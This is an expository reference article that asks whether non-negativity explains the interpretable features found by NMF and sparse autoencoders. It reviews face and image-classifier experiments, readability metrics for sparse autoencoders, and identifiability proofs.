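# Non-negativity and interpretable features in matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders

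## Non-negative codes and the question they raise

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a matrix of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative matrices. It describes complicated data as sums of simpler pieces, and is known for producing pieces that are easy to recognize. NMF drew wide attention in 1999, when Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied it to photographs of faces and got noses, mouths and other parts. They attributed this result to the non-negativity constraint.

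A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does a similar job. It reconstructs the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, from features that a person can hopefully interpret. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Like NMF, SAEs normally don't allow negative amounts of a feature, but they also use only a few features at a time, chosen from a very large set. Any of these properties, or some combination of them, could be what makes the features interpretable.

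### One formula, six methods

NMF and SAEs both belong to a family of methods called dictionary learning. Put the data in a matrix $X$ with one data vector per column: the pixel values of one picture, say, or the activity of a network as it reads one word. The aim is to find two matrices with

$$X \approx DZ.$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms, and together they form the dictionary. Each column of $Z$ is the code of one data vector, the list of how much of each atom it contains. Here is a case with three data vectors and two atoms:

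$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\2&3&3\\0&3&2\end{pmatrix}}_{X}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{D}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&2\end{pmatrix}}_{Z}$$

The third data vector, (1, 3, 2), is one helping of the first atom plus two of the second. Another factorization rebuilds the same data just as exactly:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1.5&1.5\\1&-1.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

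Now the first atom is a blend of everything and the second is a contrast. The second data vector, (0, 3, 3), is 1.5 times the blend minus 1.5 times the contrast. The blend puts an unwanted 1.5 in the first position, and subtracting the contrast removes it. Both factorizations have zero error, so the choice between them has to come from the constraints on $D$ and $Z$.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe several well-known methods as minimizing the same objective, $\|X-DZ\|^2$, under different constraints. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes that paper's claims about the stability of its dictionaries but also treats the SAE as one of many dictionary-learning methods.

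Principal component analysis (PCA) requires atoms of unit length at right angles to one another, and picks the directions along which the data vary most. Its coefficients can be positive or negative, and usually almost none are zero.

k-means clustering sorts the data vectors into k groups and replaces each vector with the average of its group. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, wrote this too as a factorization. The atoms are the group averages, and each code consists of a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The averages may have negative entries while the code never does. Let the ones and zeros become any non-negative numbers, so that a vector can belong to several groups in different amounts, and the result is semi-NMF: $Z \ge 0$, with $D$ free. NMF demands $D \ge 0$ as well, which makes sense only for data that are themselves non-negative.

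Ding and colleagues give a small example with five rows, seven columns and two atoms. Semi-NMF left a residual of 0.27944, against 0.27940 for the singular value decomposition, the calculation that underlies PCA. Forbidding negative coefficients therefore barely reduced accuracy in this case. All fourteen coefficients in the semi-NMF code were positive, which shows that a non-negative code need not be sparse.

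Classical sparse coding requires codes to be sparse but lets coefficients have either sign. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines the task as finding $x \approx Dz$ with $\|z\|_0$ small, where $\|z\|_0$ counts the non-zero coefficients. The average of this count over many inputs is the L0 of a code. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, with more atoms than the data vector has numbers. Many different codes then fit the same vector, and the sparsity requirement selects among them. Conventional algorithms run a new search for every data vector, which is too slow for the volume of data a language model produces.

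An SAE replaces the search with one pass through a small network. In the basic version an encoder computes the code and a decoder rebuilds the data:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so no coefficient can fall below zero. Training adjusts the encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, the dictionary $D$ and the two offsets $b$ to minimize

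$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The second term is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Penalizing the number of active coefficients would be more natural, but Barez and colleagues explain that this number doesn't change when a coefficient changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They also explain that designers usually hold the atoms at unit length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every atom to match.

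A latent is one coordinate of an SAE's code together with its atom. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms for the smallest Qwen3 model in their release, which has 1.7 billion parameters, with targets of 80 or 160 active latents per input. At most about one latent in a hundred is therefore active at once, and about one in eight hundred in the sparsest setting. Their SAEs use JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that also zeroes positive values below a learned threshold. Another common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest values. All of these standard versions have non-negative codes.

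| Method | Sign of code | Sign of dictionary | Sparse code? | Overcomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Either | Either | No | No |
| k-means | Non-negative (one 1, rest 0) | Either | Yes, one atom per input | Not usually |
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative | Not required | Not usually |
| Semi-NMF | Non-negative | Either | Not required | Not usually |
| Classical sparse coding | Either | Either | Yes | Usually |
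| ReLU SAE | Non-negative | Either | Yes | Usually |

Only the last row combines a non-negative code with sparsity and an overcomplete dictionary. An SAE therefore differs from PCA in all three properties, and if it does better, it is hard to tell which one is responsible. Classical sparse coding is a better match, since in the table it differs from the SAE only in the sign of the code. Semi-NMF and PCA are another useful pair. Both pairs also differ in ways the table doesn't show. An SAE computes its code in a single pass, while sparse coding uses a search, and PCA also requires its atoms to be perpendicular. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that a nonlinear step from data to code may be another essential ingredient. K-means and NMF have such a step, whereas in PCA each coefficient is a weighted sum of the data.

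### What a ban on subtraction can do

Intuitively, non-negativity should make atoms correspond to parts of the data. If nothing can be subtracted, whatever an atom adds to the description stays there, so each atom should correspond to something present in the data.

In NMF, each entry of a data vector is a sum $x_i=\sum_j d_{ij}z_j$ in which every term is zero or positive, so no term can be larger than the total. Where the data vector has a zero, every atom in use must also have a zero. In the first factorization above, (0, 3, 3) cannot contain any of the atom (1, 1, 0), because no other term could cancel its positive first entry. Similarly, an atom showing a whole face can be used only for faces that are at least as bright as the scaled atom at every pixel. This favors small, local atoms but doesn't guarantee them.

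But the argument needs both the dictionary and the code to be non-negative, and semi-NMF and SAEs constrain only the code. Consider three unit-length atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). They add up to zero, so the code (1, 1, 1) reconstructs the zero vector with three positive coefficients. Atoms can therefore still cancel in an SAE. A non-negative code only ensures that no atom is reversed, and it isn't obvious that this is enough to make atoms interpretable.

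The same three atoms show why the properties are hard to separate. Non-negative combinations of all three reach every point in the plane, but non-negative combinations of any two reach at most a wedge. In general, reaching every vector of n numbers takes n atoms if coefficients can have either sign, and at least n + 1 if they must be non-negative. So when data has both signs, a non-negative code needs an overcomplete dictionary to reconstruct every vector.

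Sparsity is the second candidate explanation for readable features. If only a few atoms account for each input, each must carry a recognizable share of it, and a person has only a few to examine. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) provides some early evidence for this explanation. On faces, PCA gave features that spread over the whole image, and NMF gave more localized ones. On small patches of natural scenes, neither method found localized features, but sparse dictionary learning with about ten non-zero coefficients per patch did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the inputs to the sparse method were centered first, but it does show that non-negativity is not always enough to produce localized features.

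The third candidate is overcompleteness. If a dictionary has fewer atoms than the data have concepts, some concepts must share an atom, and a shared atom is hard to name. Perhaps SAEs work mainly because they have enough atoms to avoid this. Overcompleteness can't be the full explanation, however, because an overcomplete dictionary leaves the code undetermined without a further constraint.

Some researchers think non-negativity does harm. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) observe that many concepts seem to have two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A signed code can represent both ends with one atom, using a positive coefficient for one and a negative coefficient for the other. A non-negative code needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions, and nothing in the code records that they belong together. Zhu and colleagues call this fragmentation, and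 they ask whether non-negative activations are essential to the success of SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes signed codes as effectively doubling the dictionary's capacity for the same number of parameters, though its measured results on real networks are mixed.

Any signed coefficient can be split into two non-negative ones attached to opposite atoms. This doubles the dictionary but leaves the number of active coefficients unchanged, because at most one of each pair is active at a time. Whether the split is a loss depends on the concepts. If "male" and "female" are opposite directions in the network, one signed latent is the shorter description. If the opposite of a readable direction is an unrelated direction, a signed latent will have two unrelated meanings, and a non-negative code is easier to interpret because it keeps them apart.

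### Neurons that seem to mean several things

Language models already contain something close to a dictionary and a code. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep a vector for each token, to which successive layers add. Part of each layer is a feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP). It takes in the token's vector $h$ and, leaving out offsets, computes

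$$a=\sigma(W_1h),\qquad \text{output}=W_2a=\sum_i a_i v_i.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The numbers $a_i$ are the MLP activations, one for each hidden neuron. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use the sum on the right to interpret the block one neuron at a time. Neuron $i$ adds a fixed vector $v_i$, a column of $W_2$, scaled by its activation $a_i$.

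In the original transformer $\sigma$ was ReLU, and the hidden layer typically has many more neurons than the token's vector has numbers. Its activations were therefore a non-negative code over an overcomplete dictionary. If those two properties were enough, one would expect neurons to be easy to read. (The comparison is loose, because a language model trains to predict text and has no reason to care about rebuilding data.)

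Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two or more concepts that look unrelated, and influences the model's behavior on each of them. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and this was a large part of the motivation for SAEs. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Suppose a network with two neurons stores three features in the three directions in the plane from the earlier example. The first neuron goes up for the first feature and down for the other two, and the second neuron goes up for the second feature and down for the third. Neither neuron has a single meaning, but an overcomplete dictionary with three atoms could give each feature its own latent.

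Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arise even without a shortage of dimensions. The case against using neurons as units of analysis has also weakened somewhat. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as SAEs, and used neurons directly to trace how a model computes its answers.

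In newer models, MLP activations are often negative as well as positive, which rules out ordinary NMF and is why Shafran and colleagues turned to semi-NMF. Many of these models also use gated neurons, which multiply two internal values. Each value can have either sign, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026) report in *GLUScope* that the four resulting combinations sometimes have quite different functions. Some apparent polysemanticity may therefore come from interpreting a neuron's positive and negative values together. In the two-neuron example, treating each sign as a separate unit makes the second neuron perfectly clear, but not the first, because its negative side still covers two features.

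### How researchers score readability

"Interpretable" can mean several things, and the measures don't all test the same one. In an intrusion test, a person sees a few items that score highly on a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. With five high-scoring items and one intruder, guessing succeeds one time in six. A high success rate means that people notice something the top items have in common. The test doesn't measure what the feature does at weaker activations or whether a network uses it.

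Human readers are slow, so researchers working with thousands of features usually hand the job to a language model. The model gets the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a description of what they share. This scales well, but a fluent description may be wrong, and it needs a test of its own. Concept detection is one such test. In the version of Shafran and colleagues, a language model writes five new sentences that express the description and five neutral ones. They measure how closely the network's activations align with the feature at each token, keep the highest value in each sentence and average over each group. The score is

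$$S_{CD}=\log\frac{\bar a_{\text{activating}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

A score of zero means the feature doesn't distinguish between the two groups, and a positive score means it responds more to the concept. A positive score is evidence that a description predicts when the feature appears, but it shows only a correlation.

To test a feature's effect by steering, researchers add its direction to the activations while the model generates text, and check whether the text moves toward the described concept. Too strong a push produces gibberish, so Shafran and colleagues have a language model grade both the presence of the concept and the fluency of the text from 0 to 2. They combine the grades with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either grade is low. They also try each feature with its sign reversed and keep the best result. This fairly tests whether a direction affects the model's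 output, but a good steering score doesn't show that the positive direction was the meaningful one.

These measures show how readable a set of features is. Attributing that readability to non-negativity requires a comparison, and each kind of evidence offers a different one. Image experiments let anyone look at the atoms directly, but pixels are already non-negative and faces have visible parts, neither of which holds for MLP activations. Proofs can establish what a constraint forces under stated assumptions, for instance that only one factorization fits the data, but not whether a person would understand that factorization. Retraining an SAE with one property changed comes closest to a controlled experiment, provided nothing else changes with it. Allowing negative coefficients, for example, also gives every atom a second direction to use. Studying single neurons avoids the artifacts that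 training a dictionary might introduce, but the researcher has to take the neurons as they are in the model.

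## Experiments on images

Matrix factorization was first restricted to non-negative values for physical reasons. Researchers who study air pollution want to know which sources contributed to each sample and by how much, and neither the composition of a source nor its contribution can be negative. The singular value decomposition has the smallest squared error for a given number of factors, but its negative values are hard to interpret as chemical concentrations, as Sapper et al. explain in *Positive matrix factorization of large error-weighted mass spectrometry datasets* (2025). In *Positive matrix factorization*, Paatero and Tapper (1994) kept the factors positive and accounted for the estimated error in each measurement. Their constraint reflected what they already knew about the data. In 1999, Lee and Seung made the more ambitious claim that the constraint leads a method to discover parts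 nobody has described to it.

### Faces and encyclopedia articles

Lee and Seung used 2,429 hand-aligned frontal photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, from the CBCL collection. They learned 49 atoms with each of three methods: NMF, PCA and vector quantization by k-means clustering. The k-means atoms were typical whole faces. The PCA atoms also spread over the whole face, but many had no obvious visual meaning. The NMF atoms were small patches resembling mouths, noses and other features, with several versions of each in different positions or shapes. Many entries in both the NMF dictionary and the code were zero, so each atom covered a limited region and each face used only some of the atoms.

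The algorithm is simple. It fills $D$ and $Z$ with random non-negative numbers and then alternates between two updates:

$$z_{jn}\leftarrow z_{jn}\sum_i d_{ij}\frac{x_{in}}{(DZ)_{in}},\qquad d_{ij}\leftarrow d_{ij}\sum_n \frac{x_{in}}{(DZ)_{in}}\,z_{jn}.$$

After each update of $D$, the algorithm rescales every atom so that its entries add up to 1. The fraction is a pixel's true value divided by its reconstructed value, so it is above 1 where the reconstruction is too low. For example, an atom might cover two pixels equally, (0.5, 0.5). If the reconstruction has half the right value at one pixel and the exact value at the other, the fractions are 2 and 1, and the atom's coefficient is multiplied by 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. These updates cannot turn a positive number negative, and an entry that is zero stays zero.

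*Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Lee and Seung, 2000) proves that updates of this kind steadily reduce both squared error and a measure based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, though they can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. On the faces, the choice of error measure made little difference to the atoms, which is some evidence that the constraints matter more than the exact objective.

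The contrast with PCA doesn't isolate the effect of non-negativity, because PCA also requires perpendicular atoms. Dropping that requirement wouldn't give a clean comparison either, since the experimenter would then need another rule for choosing among signed dictionaries that fit equally well.

The k-means result counts against the simple explanation that non-negativity alone produces parts. Its codes are never negative, and neither are its atoms, which are averages of pixel values, so k-means satisfied both of NMF's sign constraints and still produced whole faces. Unlike NMF, it could not combine several atoms to represent one face.

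Lee and Seung also discussed independent component analysis (ICA), a signed method that looks for statistically independent components. Requiring independent codes gave whole-face atoms, while requiring independent atoms gave more local ones. However, each face then needed all of the local atoms, in combinations that partly cancelled. So local atoms don't require non-negativity, although the signed code was harder to read in this case. Lee and Seung called sparseness in both the atoms and the codes crucial for a parts-based representation. They said they weren't claiming that non-negativity was sufficient, and they expected difficulty with objects that bend a lot or appear from very different viewpoints.

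Lee and Seung's other experiment used 30,991 articles from the Grolier encyclopedia. They removed the 430 most common words, counted 15,276 others in each article, and fitted NMF with 200 atoms. One atom gave high weight to "supreme", "court" and "rights", another to "president", "congress" and "senate", and both contributed to the entry on the United States Constitution. "Lead" was prominent in two atoms, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel" and the other with "person", "rules" and "law", so NMF had separated two of its meanings. These atoms are easy to read, and k-means couldn't have assigned the Constitution article to two topics. But Lee and Seung showed no PCA atoms for the same articles and relied on their own reading of the word lists, so the experiment is weak evidence about which property was responsible.

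### The same algorithm can give whole faces

In *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation* (2001), Li, Hou and colleagues tried NMF on another set of face photographs, the ORL database, and got whole faces. They proposed an extension, local NMF, which produced local features. In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (2004), Hoyer repeated plain NMF on both collections and confirmed that it gave parts on CBCL but whole faces on ORL. The *ORL Images* example in the software library Nimfa also reports whole faces from NMF with 25 atoms, and again a method with a sparseness constraint gave local features.

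Li and colleagues mainly blamed alignment, since the ORL faces don't line up as well. In NMF, each atom is tied to fixed pixels. If every nose falls on the same pixels, those pixels tend to vary together from one photograph to the next, and an atom that covers only them is useful for many faces. If the faces shift or turn, the same pixels show a nose in one photograph and a cheek in another. A shift of just two pixels is about a tenth of the width of a 19-pixel-wide picture. A local atom then no longer tracks a part, while an atom with a whole face in one position can still fit the photographs that share that position. The explanation is plausible, but two collections of different people differ in more than alignment, so the contrast between them doesn't prove it.

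Donoho and Stodden gave conditions under which NMF provably recovers the true parts, but Hoyer took a more practical approach and put the desired sparseness directly into the method. He measured the sparseness of a vector $x$ with $n$ entries as

$$\text{sparseness}(x)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\left(\sum_i|x_i|\right)\Big/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

The value is 1 when only one entry is nonzero, and 0 when all entries have the same absolute value. For (3, 4, 0, 0), the absolute values add up to 7 and the length is 5, so the sparseness is (2 − 7/5)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. The vector (3, −4, 0, 0) also scores 0.6, because the formula ignores signs. Sparseness in this sense is therefore separate from non-negativity, and an experimenter can fix one and vary the other.

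Hoyer's algorithm takes a small step that reduces the reconstruction error and then moves each constrained vector to the nearest non-negative vector with the required sparseness. Suppose the target sparseness for (3, 4, 0, 0) is 0.8 and its length must stay 5. The entries must then add up to 6, and the nearest such vector is about (1.13, 4.87, 0, 0), so the larger entry grows and the smaller one shrinks.

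The sparsity constraint can apply to the atoms, so that each covers few pixels, or to the coefficients, so that each atom appears in few images. In every run in the following table, the dictionary and the code were both non-negative.

| Images | Sparseness constraint | Atoms that Hoyer found |
|---|---|---|
| CBCL faces | None | Parts of faces |
| CBCL faces | Atoms at 0.8 | Parts of faces |
| CBCL faces | Atoms at 0.2 | Not local |
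| CBCL faces | Coefficients at 0.8 | Whole faces |
| ORL faces | None | Whole faces |
| ORL faces | Atoms raised from 0.5 to 0.75 | Change from whole faces to parts |
| Natural scenes | None | Round blobs |
| Natural scenes | Coefficients at 0.85 | Edges and lines at various angles |

This is the most informative of the face experiments because it changes only sparseness and keeps non-negativity fixed. Non-negative factorizations of the same photographs can consist of parts or of whole faces, depending on how sparse the atoms have to be. Without a sparseness constraint, NMF produced atoms with an average sparseness slightly below 0.8 on CBCL, but on ORL its atoms weren't sparse enough to be parts. Hoyer didn't test removing the sign constraint while keeping sparseness the same, though he noted that his procedure would extend easily to signed vectors.

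The row with sparse coefficients matters most for the comparison with SAEs, because an SAE's code is sparse but its usual objective doesn't make its atoms sparse. On the CBCL faces, NMF with sparse coefficients no longer learned parts. When each atom can appear in only a few images, it has to account for more of each of those images, and the result resembles k-means. The sparsity that leads NMF to learn parts such as noses is therefore different from the sparsity in SAEs.

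Sparse coefficients did help on small patches of natural scenes. Hoyer filtered the patches, then applied sign splitting to the data, putting positive and negative contrast in separate channels so that NMF could accept it. Plain NMF found circular blobs, which he called "dull", and adding a sparseness constraint produced oriented edges and lines instead. This is a cleaner comparison than the one in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, since both of Hoyer's methods were non-negative. Non-negativity also seems unnecessary for such features, since Bruno Olshausen and David Field had obtained similar ones in 1996 from a sparse code that allowed negative coefficients.

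Whole-face atoms can be readable too. *Deep Matrix Factorizations* (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020) describes a version of semi-NMF that factorizes the code repeatedly to produce several layers of features. Applied with three layers to the CMU-PIE face dataset, it gave faces that differ in pose at the first layer, expression at the second and identity at the third. Such features can have clear descriptions, such as "turned to the left" or "surprised". Semi-NMF has the same sign pattern as an SAE, so these features may be a better guide to what to expect from SAEs than parts such as noses and mouths. However, the demonstration doesn't test the effect of non-negativity, because it didn't include a signed version for comparison.

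Other researchers applied the constraint to neural networks, usually to the weights. Lemme, Reinhart and Steil (2012) trained an autoencoder with non-negative weights and sparse codes on handwritten digits and faces. Chorowski and Zurada (2015) kept the weights non-negative in networks that classify digits and news stories, and argued that this made the networks easier to understand. Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2016) added a penalty on negative weights to a sparse autoencoder, and reported that its features looked more like parts than an ordinary sparse autoencoder's did.

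Hosseini-Asl and colleagues came fairly close to changing non-negativity alone, because both of the autoencoders they compared had a sparsity penalty. But the ordinary autoencoder already had a non-negative code, since its hidden units can't go below zero. The added penalty changed the sign of the weights, including those that form the atoms. The comparison is therefore evidence that a non-negative dictionary helps produce parts, and today's SAEs don't have such a dictionary.

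### Factorizing the activations of image networks

A photograph of a face has visible parts in predictable places. The activations inside an image classifier are a harder case, and closer to what SAEs work on. Many image classifiers use ReLU, so their activations are non-negative and ordinary NMF applies.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, applied NMF to the activations of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. Each layer of a convolutional network applies the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position in the picture. They arranged the activations for one picture as a table of positions by channels, and used NMF to reduce it to a few groups of channels that are active together. They wrote that these groups "seem more independent and semantically meaningful" than groups found without the non-negativity constraint, though less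 efficient at representing the activations. They based this comparison on their experience and didn't report a measured test of it. The groups found for one picture also didn't carry over to another.

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) ran a test with people to compare NMF, k-means and PCA on activations from the last convolutional layers of image classifiers. Each method produced ten atoms for each class of images, such as a breed of dog, and the researchers kept the five that counted most toward the class. They illustrated each atom with five images that scored highly on it, highlighting the regions responsible. Participants then saw a new image with one region highlighted and had to say which of the five atoms that region belonged to, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

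The study had 157 participants, each of whom saw one method and one of three combinations of network and images. ImageNet is a large general collection of photographs, and CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, CUB birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

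NMF beat PCA in all three (p < 0.001 for each), but it beat k-means significantly only with Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to describe each atom in one or two words, and measured how similar the descriptions were. On the birds, NMF and k-means both scored 0.70 and PCA scored 0.59, but the differences on ImageNet weren't statistically significant. Participants were mostly about as confident and satisfied with PCA's atoms as with NMF's, even where they were much worse at recognizing PCA's. This is a reason not to rely on people's impressions of an explanation.

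This is good evidence that NMF atoms are easier to recognize than PCA atoms, and it suggests that non-negativity contributes to the difference. On these activations, k-means atoms and codes are also non-negative, and k-means did better than PCA with ResNet50 on both collections. With Inception-V3, however, it was hardly better than PCA (p = 0.754), so non-negative methods don't always have a clear advantage.

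The study didn't vary sign alone, either. PCA atoms are perpendicular, and PCA measures activations from their average instead of from zero. The display may also have put PCA at a disadvantage. The sign of a PCA atom is arbitrary, so the end that is easier to interpret can be the negative one, but participants saw only the images with high positive scores. A fairer test of signed codes would show both ends of each atom or let the researchers choose the better one. I expect PCA would do somewhat better then, though it is hard to guess how much of the 24-to-37-point gap on ResNet50 would disappear.

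PCA was also the most faithful of the three methods, since replacing the activations with their PCA reconstruction changed the network's predictions least. NMF came close, and k-means was the worst. A signed method can therefore preserve more of what the network computes even when people find its atoms harder to recognize.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested whether NMF atoms help people predict a network's decisions. They cut images into crops and applied NMF to the network's activations on those crops, with 25 atoms per factorization. Participants studied a classifier's decisions with an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new images without one. The main comparison was with ACE, an earlier method that divides images into segments and clusters their activations. To make this comparison fair, one group saw the NMF atoms without the heatmaps that CRAFT normally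 adds.

On a task with huskies and wolves, people who saw only the NMF atoms predicted the classifier's output correctly about 85% of the time, averaged over three sessions, compared with 71% for ACE and 62% for no explanation. On photographs of leaves, accuracy was 85% with NMF and 79% with ACE. On two species of fox, people did worse with either method (53% with NMF and 47% with ACE) than with no explanation (60%), so atoms that look meaningful are not always useful. NMF's advantage over ACE can't be attributed to non-negativity, because ACE also prepares the images differently and allows each segment to belong to only one cluster.

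Fel and colleagues also ran an intrusion test, in which people saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different atom. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and non-experts 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers split an atom into finer ones by applying NMF again at an earlier layer, the rates rose to 75% and 67%, though only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant. People clearly find these atoms coherent. But the researchers tested PCA and ICA only computationally, so there is no human score for a signed method to compare with NMF's.

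To separate the contribution of NMF from that of the network, Fel and colleagues also ran the same procedure on a network with random weights. The atoms for "chain saw" were then mainly groups of similar colors, whereas in the trained network they had included the engine, the saw blade and a human head. Non-negativity was the same in both cases, so training must account for much of what makes the atoms meaningful.

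These network studies predate the widespread use of SAEs, and none included one. They show that people can recognize features from dictionaries that are far from overcomplete. However, the task was easier than an SAE's because each dictionary covered only one picture or one class of images. Even if 25 atoms are plenty for chain saws, a dictionary may need many more to cover everything a network can recognize.

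## Proofs about whether non-negativity determines the factors

Hoyer got both parts and whole faces from the same photographs, and his factors were always non-negative. If several non-negative factorizations fit the data equally well, non-negativity alone doesn't determine the factors. The choice then depends on something else, perhaps only the random numbers the algorithm started from. Mathematicians have found some conditions under which only one factorization fits.

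The difficulty is that one factorization leads to others. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$X=DZ=(DQ)(Q^{-1}Z).$$

Some choices of $Q$ only reorder the atoms or rescale them, for example by doubling an atom and halving its coefficients. A factorization is identifiable if all the alternatives differ from it only in these ways. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) uses the fact that a non-negative matrix has a non-negative inverse only if it just reorders and rescales. Any other $Q$ therefore involves a subtraction, either in the new atoms or in the new coefficients. Subtracting from a zero entry gives a negative result, which the constraint forbids, but a small subtraction is allowed if every entry is well above zero. The proofs therefore depend on zeros in the factors as well as on non-negativity.

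Identifiable atoms need not be readable, but Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, argue that identifiability and readability are closely connected. If real sources generated the data, a method without a unique answer may return mixtures of them. They compare the five topics that each of two methods found in 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model whose numbers are probabilities and so never negative, spread words about the Lewinsky scandal over several topics. AnchorFree, which has an identifiability guarantee, gave separate topics to the scandal, a strike at General Motors, a space shuttle mission, the basketball finals and a school shooting. This is only one example, and the methods differ in other ways too, but it shows that non-negative topics can be muddled.

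### Fitting a cone around the data

*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) restates the problem geometrically. The cone of a dictionary is the set of all non-negative combinations of its atoms. For example, the cone of two atoms in a plane is a wedge. An exact factorization with $Z\ge 0$ exists whenever the cone contains all the data.

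Widening the dictionary's cone keeps the data inside it, so requiring $Z\ge 0$ alone leaves infinitely many dictionaries. NMF also requires $D\ge 0$, which limits how far the cone can widen because it must stay within the positive orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative.

Non-negativity often allows many choices of factors. For example, the data vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) lie in the cone generated by (1, 0) and (0, 1), in the cone generated by (3, 1) and (1, 3), and in their own cone. If the data also included a point on each axis, the two factors would have to lie along the axes.

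*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) describes an exact test for whether a two-atom factorization is unique. Each atom must be positive somewhere that the other is zero, and each must appear in some data vector without the other. The example at the start of this reference, with atoms (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), passes. Only the first atom has a positive first entry, only the second has a positive third entry, and each atom has a data vector that is a multiple of it. That readable factorization is therefore the only NMF of those data with two atoms.

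With more atoms, a similar condition is still necessary, though no longer sufficient. Suppose atom $d_1$ is positive everywhere that atom $d_2$ is. Then a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of $d_2$ can come out of $d_1$ without making anything negative, and a larger coefficient on $d_2$ makes up for it:

$$(d_1-\varepsilon d_2)\,z_1+d_2\,(z_2+\varepsilon z_1)=d_1z_1+d_2z_2.$$

A dictionary that contains both a whole face and a nose, for example, is never identifiable. The same argument applies to the code, so the factorization isn't unique if one atom is active in every image where another is.

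### The swimmer and its torso

Donoho and Stodden also gave conditions under which NMF must find the true parts. They considered images made of several parts, each of which can take several positions, and required three things:

- Each image is a non-negative sum of parts in particular positions.
- Every part in every position has a pixel of its own, which no other part or position uses.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

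They proved that, under these conditions, only one cone with the right number of atoms fits among the cones in the space that the true atoms span. NMF then recovers each part in each position as a separate atom.

To test this, they drew a stick figure called the swimmer, with a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb can take four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 images. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all sixteen limb positions. But the torso, which appears in every image, didn't get its own atom, and faint copies of it showed up in several of the limb atoms.

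Every swimmer image shows the left arm in exactly one of four positions, so if all four left-arm atoms include the torso, every image gets the torso exactly once. The four atoms of any other limb could include the torso instead, or all sixteen atoms could include it at a quarter of its strength. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016) show in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* that the swimmer images therefore have infinitely many factorizations, and that removing the torso leaves only one. One of their examples has two parts with three positions each, plus one pixel that is always on. That pixel can have the value $1-t$ in the first part's atoms and $t$ in the second part's, for any $t$ from 0 to 1.

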